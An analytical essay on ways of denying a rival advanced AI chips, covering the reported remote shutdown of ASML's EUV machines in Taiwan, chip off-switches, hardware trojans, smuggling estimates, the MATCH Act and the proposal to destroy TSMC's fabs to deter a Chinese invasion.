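# Declared remote disablement of chip-making tools and AI chips compared with covert hardware trojans

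## What open and hidden ways are there to deny a rival advanced chips?

Compute denial means leaving a rival without usable advanced chips or the means to make them. Governments care about it because large AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which, unlike algorithms and datasets, are physical objects that cannot be copied over the internet. Export controls are the familiar form, but they work at a border and lose most of their force once the goods have crossed it or an army has captured the territory where the goods are. For those cases, some strategists and engineers have proposed arranging in advance for the machines, factories or chips to stop working. A state can tell the rival about this arrangement or hide it.

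### Who designs, makes and services what

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, is a chip built to train and run AI models. Companies that sell accelerators usually don't own fabs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain with very few companies at each stage: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and ASML of the Netherlands and some others supply the manufacturing tools. Taiwan made around 90% of the world's most advanced chips in 2024, according to a Bloomberg story from that May, carried by the Bangkok Post.

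ASML is the only company that sells machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, see no current alternative to these machines for chips at five nanometers and below, the class that includes the most advanced accelerators. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has reached seven nanometers with an older generation of tools by printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer, but this method is expensive, yields more defective chips and becomes less competitive as the patterns get finer.

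An EUV machine costs more than €200 million and is about the size of a bus. It weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, according to ASML's description, reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML supplies the spare parts, while some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves.

Three companies, each under a different government, have different kinds of access. ASML knows how the chip-making tool works and services it. TSMC runs the factory. Nvidia decides what goes into the accelerator's circuits and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A government that wants to disable a tool or chip has to work through whichever company has access to it, or bypass that company.

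One hidden way to deny a rival advanced chips is to use a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry with a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. Anyone with access to the design could add one before fabrication. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists trojans among the threats that make checking necessary at that stage, since flaws introduced then can stay undetected into deployment. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) mentions trojans in accelerators that corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or leak information. A trojan meant to deny compute would have a cruder payload, which would stop the chip or make it work too badly to be useful.

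### Captured fabs and smuggled chips

In the first of two situations, China invades Taiwan and captures TSMC's fabs in working order. China would then have machines that the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell to China.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence. In response to the dispute, Gilli and colleagues argue that possessing such a machine could speed up learning about its components and reveal some design choices, but would not provide experience of integrating the whole system, relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine at competitive performance.

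That argument only partly applies to captured fabs. An invader would find machines already installed and tuned, and perhaps some of the people who run them. It could make chips without reproducing anything, for as long as parts, materials and staff held out. A remote shutdown would add little to the withdrawal of service if production would stop within weeks anyway, but a lot if it could continue for a year or more.

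In the second situation, the rival buys or smuggles finished accelerators instead of making them, as has been happening for years. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the scale of smuggling into China in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. It combines two estimates of the total through the end of 2025. The first used indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, scaled up to account for undetected cases, and gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each one moved, and gave a median of about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

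That interval is wide largely because no one knows what share of smuggling is detected, which the researchers estimate at between 10% and 80%. Individual cases are large. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had denied that chips were being diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after Huang's 11-hour interview with two House committees on December 1, 2026, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

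China gets some of its AI computing power legally. Before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Those imports came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies also rent computing power in foreign data centers, which US rules generally permit. Rented chips don't need a remote off switch because the data center operator can end access by closing the customer's account.

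### The options

The table sorts the means of disablement by what they act on and how openly they are acknowledged. An option is "reported" if the public knows of it only from press reports or leaks and its holder neither confirms nor denies it.

| Target | Declared, or proposed in public | Reported | Covert | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (EUV machine) | Refusal of parts and servicing, as an extension of existing export bans | Remote shutdown of the machines in Taiwan | An implant hidden in the machine | Future production |
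| Factory (fab) | Destruction of Taiwan's fabs if China invades | Nothing as specific as the EUV report | Secret preparations for sabotage | Future production |
| Chip (AI accelerator) | An off-switch that stops the chip unless it keeps receiving valid permission to run | Nothing as specific as the EUV report | A hardware trojan | Computing power already installed |

The covert column lists what someone could attempt and is not evidence that anyone has. The "declared" column needs almost as much caution, because a declared option is strictly one whose holder openly says it exists, and hardly anything in the table meets that standard.

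The evidence for the EUV shutdown, often cited as the model of an open deterrent, comes from anonymous sources in the Bloomberg story; ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article by two scholars in the US Army War College's journal, proposed destroying the fabs. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, had also publicly favoured destroying TSMC's plants in an invasion, according to Tom's Hardware. His statement did not make this the declared policy of Washington or Taipei.

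Most chip off-switches exist only as designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes placing thousands of small security circuits in each future accelerator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and placed enforcement embedded in the hardware among the least mature.

American lawmakers have concentrated on a milder measure, location verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to tell where their chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted methods as inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip itself. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed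 in March 2026, which sets a standard of "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Location verification does not by itself stop a chip, so an accelerator found in Shenzhen would keep working after American officials learned it was there.

Even this is not yet law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in that package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

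### Why one option cannot stand in for another

Disabling a chip-making tool or a fab stops a rival from producing new chips there, but the accelerators already in its data centers keep running. Disabling the chips themselves shuts down those accelerators, though the rival can still make or buy more.

A rival that loses its source of new chips falls further behind over time, while one that loses its installed chips suffers a sudden loss but can replace them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. At a steady rate, the accumulated total also doubles every nine months, so each nine months of sales adds about as much computing power as all earlier sales together. Suppose a rival's supply grows at this pace. If it keeps its installed chips but loses its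 source of new ones, after nine months it has half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after eighteen months a quarter. If it loses every installed chip but keeps its source, it drops to nothing at once and returns to its old level nine months later. China's actual supply has been too erratic to follow such a curve, but the contrast does not depend on the exact rate.

The options also affect different targets. A trojan in an Nvidia accelerator would not disable a captured fab, whose new owner could print other designs on the same machines. The covert counterpart of the EUV shutdown would be an implant in the lithography tool, and the people in a position to place one work for ASML and its suppliers, not for a chip designer in California. An off-switch in next year's accelerators would not affect the hundreds of thousands already in China, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18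 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, followed by another four years before enough chips carry them. A state worried about an invasion in 2027 would therefore need different options from one worried about smuggling in 2032.

### Deterring and depriving

A state might want any of these options either to deter a rival from invading or smuggling, or to deprive it of computing power if deterrence fails. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two purposes.

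Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains. Denial applies to an invader who wants Taiwan's fabs but expects to find them disabled, and to a smuggler whose chips will stop working without a licence. Destroying the fabs could also serve as punishment, because China's own industry would suffer from the loss of Taiwanese chips. The *Broken Nest* article presents its plan as "deterrence by punishment", as quoted by Datacenter Dynamics. Neither form does much to deter a government that wants the island for its own sake and regards the fabs as a bonus.

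Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, whereas depriving it of chips requires a mechanism that works. A shutdown command that would fail when used can still deter Beijing if Beijing expects it to succeed. A working trojan cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, and revealing it may make it less effective, since the rival can then search its chips, isolate them or buy elsewhere. Strategists call a military capability clandestine if it loses much of its effect once the adversary knows of it. Disclosure can also weaken a declared option, because an invader who has read about remote shutdown has time to plan for it.

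Three tests help in comparing the options. The first is credibility, meaning how far the adversary believes that a threat can and will be carried out. This depends on whether the act is technically feasible and how much it would harm the state threatening it. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so if the US government destroyed the world's main source of advanced chips, it would mainly cut off its own country's supply. China can work this out too, which makes the threat less credible.

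The second test is escalation, which means whether preparing or using an option makes a conflict wider or more violent. Letting a licence lapse and bombing a factory may both cause a chip shortage, but the targeted government is unlikely to treat them alike.

The third test, discovery risk, is hardest on the covert methods. It covers both the chance that someone finds a hidden implant before its owner uses it and the harm that would follow. Part of that harm would fall on the company whose name is on the product, because customers in friendly countries run the same chips and would want to know whether theirs have the implant too. A documented off-switch has no secret to expose, but buyers know about it before they pay, and some may buy from someone else.

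## Can the EUV machines in Taiwan be switched off from abroad?

The EUV machines in Taiwan can probably be switched off from abroad as long as a data link to them is working, but the public evidence is one news story based on anonymous sources. The machines would also eventually stop without any command if ASML no longer supplied parts and engineers. The longer they could run without that support, the more difference a remote shutdown would make. The best evidence on how long they could run comes from a dispute in Washington over older ASML machines in China.

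### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* appeared on May 21, 2024, the day after Lai Ching-te became president of Taiwan. Two of its sources said American officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk.

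ASML can force its EUV machines to shut off as part of regular servicing and updates, according to sources cited in the Bangkok Post's version of the Bloomberg story. The South China Morning Post ran the same story under the headline *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, which attributes the ability to both companies, but the sources described only ASML's method.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined Bloomberg's requests for comment, and the White House National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not reply. Nobody has published how the shutdown works, whether it locks the software or damages parts, or whether ASML has ever tried it on a customer's machine. It is also unknown what happens to a machine that has lost its connection, or whether TSMC agreed to the arrangement in its contract. ASML also had a reason to sound confident,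 because it was answering a worried government that controls its exports.

Bloomberg supported the story with a remark by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, which it said came from a September interview with CNN. The transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) shows the interview aired on July 31, 2022, almost two years before the Bloomberg story. Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*, written the week after the broadcast, also places the interview just before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

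"Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu said, adding that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable" because it depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. Bloomberg took his remark as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order, but Liu did not mention a switch. The remark is evidence that TSMC expected its fabs to fail without outside support, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can turn the machines off by command.

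### Sending a command

For an active shutdown, ASML needs a working link to the machine and software on it that will carry out the order. Bloomberg's sources did not say how fast the shutdown would take effect, but with a working link, a stop command should work within minutes.

Chip production would end more gradually than EUV operation. An advanced wafer spends about three months in a fab, and wafers that had already passed their EUV steps could continue through the other machines. The reported shutdown also does not cover TSMC's many deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the previous generation of lithography machines. Whoever captured the fabs could try to make seven-nanometer chips with these scanners, as SMIC does in China.

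Whether anyone could reverse the shutdown depends on its unpublished design. ASML could lift a software lock after a false alarm or once an invader had withdrawn. A captor with the right software and people might also be able to lift it. A command that damaged a component would be harder to undo because ASML would have to supply the replacement, but sending one by mistake would also be far more expensive.

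The simplest way to defeat the shutdown command is to stop it from arriving. China could cut Taiwan's communications before ASML sent it, or soldiers in the fab could disconnect the machines. In either case, the machines would keep running. ASML could in principle prevent this by making each machine stop unless it regularly received a new authorisation, but an earthquake or a broken cable could then halt most of the world's advanced chip production. TSMC seems very unlikely to accept that risk, and none of Bloomberg's sources described such a design. If the machines do wait for a command, ASML has to send it while the link is still up, possibly before anyone is sure that an invasion has begun.

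TSMC's joint service contract gives its engineers access to the machines' systems, so they could stop the machines on site without any link to the Netherlands. They would also be best placed to restart them, if they stayed and either cooperated or were forced to. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. This suggests that TSMC limits what leaves the fab, but it doesn't show which commands can enter.

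### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

A remote lock has worked on captured machinery at least once. In spring 2022, Russian troops emptied a farm-equipment dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported in May that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters priced at $300,000 each. Some of the machines went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. The dealership could track them by GPS, and a remote lock stopped the thieves from starting the harvesters.

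CNN's account came from an unnamed local businessman. He also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the harvesters would bring in some money even if sold as spare parts. It is not publicly known whether the consultants succeeded.

The lock deprived the thieves of working machines but did not deter the theft. The thieves either didn't know about it or didn't expect it to matter. The harvesters were easier to reach remotely than machines in a besieged fab would be, because they were far from the fighting, where communications still worked. But breaking the lock on an EUV machine would be less useful than breaking the lock on a harvester, because the thief would still have to keep the machine running without ASML.

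### Withholding parts and engineers

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and debris from the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Gilli and colleagues describe thousands of interdependent processes in the machine that have to stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom. Small errors in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce the share of usable chips. A machine that isn't maintained may therefore become useless for making advanced chips while it can still run.

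Bloomberg's sources said in 2024 that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how many days or months that would take. In June 2026, ASML stressed that the machines need ongoing maintenance by its own employees, Techzine reported. ASML had an interest in emphasising this dependence because it was denying that one of the machines had reached China, but Bloomberg's sources had already made much the same point.

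ASML and its suppliers could withhold service without any special device, by stopping deliveries and calling their staff home. The Dutch government, which already bans EUV exports to China, would have strong reason to insist on it. Cutting the cables would not help the captor, who would also lose remote diagnosis. ASML could later resume deliveries, although machines that had stood idle would need careful work before they printed good chips again. The main weakness of withholding service is that it takes effect slowly.

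A captor could slow it further. TSMC presumably keeps some spare parts in stock. Some of the engineers might also stay, although Evertiq's *ASML*, a trade-press article on the Bloomberg story, calls this unlikely and predicts that the machines would stop without them. Its view that they would go assumes that they can leave. ASML hires most of its service engineers in China locally, and if it does the same in Taiwan, many of them live on the island with their families.

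The captor could also strip some machines to repair others. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has ten essential modules, that each fails once a year on average, and that there are no spares. A single machine would run for about five weeks before something broke. With a large fleet, the captor could take working modules out of broken machines, so the fleet would shrink only as fast as any one kind of module failed. After a year, about 37% of the machines would still be running, compared with almost none without stripping. The true benefit would be smaller, because real modules need precise alignment after a transfer and nobody can salvage spent gas or worn-out mirrors. Even so, TSMC is ASML's biggest EUV customer, and a fleet that large would probably last much longer than a single machine.

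Even if only some of the EUV machines kept working, they would be valuable to China. According to Epoch AI, China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022, and TSMC makes most of the chips that provide that computing power. Captured fabs working at a tenth of their normal pace could roughly match China's recent supply, if China also had the chip designs and the specialised memory that AI accelerators need.

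However, the supply of the light-sensitive chemical that coats each wafer might fail before the lithography machines do. The chemical comes mostly from Japan, according to *Lithography War*, an essay by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography (@lithos_graphein, 2026). A fab that ran out of it would stop even if every EUV machine worked.

### How long do machines run without their maker?

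Congress has been arguing about almost exactly this question. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, to use the full name in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), is a bill to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chip-making tools in China. For ASML it mainly concerns DUV machines, since the company says it has never shipped an EUV machine there. American toolmakers already may not service Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

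Supporters of the bill believe ending service would do serious damage. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the tools to be inoperable within a year if this work stops. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues more cautiously that servicing extends the life of machines that might otherwise become unusable. It adds that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without servicing.

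ChinaTalk also gives reasons to doubt the one-year figure. Most of the service engineers are Chinese employees or subcontractors, who would stay in China and could do the same work for a Chinese employer at a higher salary. Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV scanner needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and the authorised suppliers are ASML's own subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is unclear from the bill whether they could still deliver. If they couldn't, the Chinese company RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell many other parts, sometimes made from leaked designs.

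ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows what would happen. It does not expect Chinese fabs to halt suddenly, but it regards lithography as the one area where China has no adequate replacement, so that losing the ASML machines could end its advanced chipmaking for some years. Chinese fabs have continued to make advanced chips under the existing ban on American service, which shows that they can survive losing some toolmakers' support. But this is a poor guide to lithography, because the banned companies mostly make tools for etching wafers, depositing material on them and inspecting them, and Chinese etching and deposition equipment is already close to the frontier.

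@lithos_graphein opposes the bill for a different reason. About 350 immersion scanners, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, are operating in China, and the essay values them at more than $25 billion. If ASML had to end its service contracts, a Chinese toolmaker called Shanghai Aishengna could service the scanners and take them apart. It would also gain access to machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs cannot see. On this view, the service contract keeps the technology under Western control even when the machine is in China.

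Nobody can check a pseudonymous author's credentials, and the 350 is an estimate. The argument about data also requires the scanners to keep running, because a stopped scanner produces none. If the supporters are right that the machines would soon stop, that part of the danger largely disappears and the risk of dismantling remains. CNAS also answers the general complaint that controls encourage China to build its own tools, replying that Chinese engineers already learn from the machines ASML sells and services. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, nonetheless said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has a financial interest in the matter, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. *ASML caught between US and China over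 MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

The bill has not become law, so nobody has seen what happens when service ends. Members of both parties introduced it on April 2, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by July 22, according to TrendForce (2026). Its sponsors removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept a countrywide restriction on immersion scanners (Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes that version). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Negotiators had also replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission, as Faisal (2026) reported on December 4 in *US Congress Moves to Ban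 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Four days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027.

The dispute suggests a rough range for how long a captor could keep Taiwan's EUV machines running. EUV machines are more delicate than DUV scanners, and no Chinese company is known to sell replacements for their most specialised parts, so they should fail sooner than the scanners in China would. TSMC's experienced staff, stocks and large fleet would help keep them running longer. A captor might keep a shrinking share of the machines going for some months, but that is a guess, and the public evidence does not rule out a few weeks or more than a year. If the machines could run for months, a successful remote shutdown would deny the captor a useful amount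 of production.

### Who could give the order?

ASML is the only organisation that Bloomberg's sources said could disable the machines remotely. At least four others would have, or want, a say in the decision.

| Who | What it could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Send the reported shutdown command; withdraw parts and engineers | The machines belong to a customer, and the link may be down |
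| TSMC | Stop the machines on site | Its staff would be in danger, and it would be halting its own business |
| Dutch government | Press ASML to act; forbid exports and service | It is unclear whether it could legally order a shutdown in a foreign factory |
| Taiwanese government | Instruct TSMC | It might lose contact with the fabs, or control of them |
| US government | Lobby the other four; restrict service that relies on American technology | It has no known channel to the machines |

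Washington's legal power over ASML comes from the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls before Washington applied this rule on its own. In theory, Washington could then fine a company that disobeyed, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. These powers to prevent trade and service could hasten the slow failure of the machines, but they do not obviously allow an American official to make ASML send a shutdown command.

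The Dutch government also disputes how far American authority should reach. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to try to block the bill. ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. The Dutch government might well be more cooperative during an invasion of Taiwan than in a trade dispute. But if several governments had to agree on the order, the link to the fabs could be lost before they did, unless they had settled beforehand who decides and on what signal. They have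 not announced any such arrangement.

### What a disabled machine is still worth

A locked EUV machine cannot print chips, but whoever seized it could still take it apart and study parts that China cannot buy, including optics from the German company Zeiss. There is some evidence that this would be useful. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. According to Gilli and colleagues' summary of the report, former ASML engineers helped build the prototype by reverse-engineering older machines and studying their components.

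An American suspicion raised the question again in June 2026. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one, in a statement quoted by Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. Taken literally, this covers only ASML's own shipments, so it would be true even if another owner had passed a machine on. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, went further and said the company tracks every EUV tool it has shipped, according to Digital Today.

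If Lutnick's suspicion were correct, it would matter for Taiwan too. An EUV machine operating in China would have escaped any remote shutdown and be running without official service, so both ways of disabling the machines would have failed at least once. A machine sitting there in pieces would be much weaker evidence that these methods can fail.

Gilli and colleagues argued in July that having a machine is not enough to reproduce it. The prototype so far fits that argument, because the laboratory had parts and former ASML engineers but still had no production machine.

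A captor could learn more from whole fabs than from a single smuggled machine, though. It could dismantle some machines while keeping others for comparison, question the engineers who had run them, and study the production records. A remote shutdown would leave almost all of these sources intact, whereas physically destroying the fabs would remove much of them. Losing these sources would have little effect on China's chip supply during a war, because turning captured parts into a new lithography industry would take years. The loss would matter more to a government that expected to compete with China for decades afterwards.

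## Would a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs deter an invasion?

A threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs would probably not deter an invasion by itself. McKinney and Harris, the scholars who made the idea famous, proposed it in *Broken Nest* (2021) as one of several penalties, to be combined with reassurances to Beijing. The threat has since become a weaker punishment, because American export controls already bar China from buying the best chips TSMC makes. But it has become more important as a way to keep the fabs from an invader, because they make most of the world's AI accelerators.

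### The argument of *Broken Nest*

McKinney and Harris argue that for decades China expected to lose a war over Taiwan because the US Navy would intervene, but that by 2021 it could probably take the island even if the Americans came. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They also argue that the United States could regain its old advantage only through an arms race that it could not easily win, and that China has reason to doubt that the United States would risk a nuclear war for Taiwan. They therefore propose to deter China by convincing it that even a successful invasion would be a mistake.

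This starting point is doubtful. Roger Cliff (2022), a specialist on China's military at the Army War College, disputed it in the podcast *Broken Nest - China and Taiwan (Part 2)*. In a 2015 analysis, Cliff had concluded that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term, and he thought that focused American investment could keep it that way. McKinney later estimated, in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, that China would need about half a million soldiers on the island and would have to land 50,000 a day. At that rate the landings would take ten days, which is hard to reconcile with 14 hours.

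The case for punishment rests on more than the military balance. In *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial*, Sisson (2022) argued that American interests in Taiwan did not justify the costs and risks of relying on denial.

McKinney and Harris's next premise is that Beijing wants things besides Taiwan, including economic growth, calm at home and secure borders. The Communist Party has also set deadlines of 2035 and 2049 for modernising the country. It has put off taking Taiwan before, and McKinney and Harris want to make the island unattractive to it again. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back yet, even as a gift, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries and "not wantable".

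Their main proposal is to threaten to destroy TSMC. They describe it as China's most important chip supplier, with Samsung the only alternative for the most advanced designs, and say China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. Without TSMC's fabs, the argument goes, China's high-tech industries would stall during the war and the damage would last for years afterward, endangering a party that justifies its rule by growth and stability. If Beijing firmly expected this, it would have much less reason to want the island.

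### The rest of the package

Destroying the fabs was only one of the proposed penalties. Taiwan would also buy mobile missiles and sea mines and prepare its 23.5 million people for a long resistance, possibly including guerrilla warfare. Washington would plan sanctions in advance, above all on chips, and get South Korea and other allies to join. It might also signal that an attack on Taiwan would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

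The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. McKinney said in a December 2021 interview that an industry can eventually rebuild its factories, but only if it still has the people who know how.

McKinney and Harris also suggested that Taiwan make and publicise plans to hit chip factories on the mainland with cruise and ballistic missiles, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai. Otherwise, China's own fabs would keep running after Taiwan's were destroyed. But missile strikes don't fit their summary of the plan, which refers to "nonmilitary means of severe punishment". According to The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, Taiwan would have to justify attacking civilian factories under the law of armed conflict. How hard that would be depends on how much a given factory supplied China's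 military.

The other half of the plan was to reassure Beijing. Beijing weighs the consequences of invading against those of waiting, so Washington can also deter an invasion by making waiting more tolerable. McKinney and Harris wanted the United States to state plainly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence and won't try to change the status quo by small steps, while still opposing any use of force.

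Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected, in a reply in the same journal, that Washington was already offering these reassurances, and Cliff agreed. *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) partially answers this objection by counting 27 American "firsts" in dealings with Taiwan since Donald Trump took a phone call from its president in 2016, such as a visit to the White House by Taiwan's chief of the general staff. American policy may have stayed the same on paper while Beijing saw it changing in practice.

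McKinney and Harris say outright that no single one of these penalties would be enough. They think that all of them together might be.

### An automatic trigger and a public promise

If China invades despite a threat to destroy the fabs, carrying out the threat would wreck Taiwan's most valuable industry after deterrence had already failed. Taipei would then have good reason to hold back, and Beijing can foresee this.

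One of McKinney and Harris's two remedies is an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs "once an invasion was confirmed". It would take the decision away from people who might change their minds at the last moment. But if a person has to confirm the invasion, that person could also back out. Sensors could confirm it instead, but then a false alarm could destroy the fabs. Taiwan would also have to convince China that the mechanism exists and works, which would give China a chance to plan how to disable it. McKinney and Harris do not describe how the mechanism would be designed, and nobody is publicly known to have built one.

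Their other remedy is for Taiwan's leaders to announce now that they will never let an adversary take the industry. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders lose support at home if they make a public threat in a crisis and then back down. This theory doesn't fit the case well. Many Taiwanese voters would probably be relieved if their president broke a promise to blow up TSMC. And if China had conquered the island, voters would have no free election in which to punish the president.

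McKinney and Harris point to Sweden in the Second World War as a precedent. Citing a 1960 article by the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Hägglöf, they say that Sweden threatened to destroy its iron ore mines, on which German industry depended, as part of its strategy for deterring Nazi Germany. Germany never invaded Sweden, so the threat may have helped.

But Germany also had less to gain from invading, because Sweden was selling it the ore, roughly ten million tonnes a year for much of the war. From the summer of 1940 until August 1943, Sweden also let German soldiers cross the country by rail to and from Norway, and in June 1941 it let an armed division through to Finland. Germany was getting most of what it wanted without fighting, and it needed its troops elsewhere, so this case doesn't show how much the threat to the mines helped deter an invasion.

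The comparison with Taiwan fails in two ways. Ore was one of the main things Germany wanted from Sweden, but China wants the island itself. Germany could also keep buying ore as long as it left Sweden alone, while China cannot legally buy TSMC's best chips even if it doesn't invade. The Swedish example therefore supports combining a threat with trade more than it supports a threat alone.

### What officials in Taipei and Washington have said

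Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea, as *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) documents. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, told lawmakers there were no plans to disable the fabs in a war. He said that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it would not be able to lay golden eggs. The economics ministry said that stability in the Taiwan Strait was the best investment in the supply chain. In May 2023 the defence minister said that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the industry either.

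The defence minister was responding to talk in Washington. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, had said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. That May, the Democratic congressman Seth Moulton mentioned, without endorsing it, one idea people were discussing, which was warning Beijing that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded. According to Tom's Hardware, Elbridge Colby, later Trump's Pentagon nominee, called destroying TSMC imperative if China tried to capture it, and did not want to leave the job to Taiwan's government or military.

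Colby's position differs from the broken nest strategy, although the press has treated them as the same. McKinney and Harris designed their plan so that the United States would not have to fight, and they warn that it depends on Washington doing nothing that China's leaders would consider an act of war. China's leaders would very likely consider an American air strike on the fabs an act of war. Harris also told ChinaTalk that Taiwan needs its own deterrents, which don't depend on who is US president.

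The United States might be more willing than Taiwan to destroy the fabs because they aren't its own, so China might find an American threat easier to believe. But losing the chips would still hurt the United States badly, and Taiwanese soldiers might defend the fabs against it.

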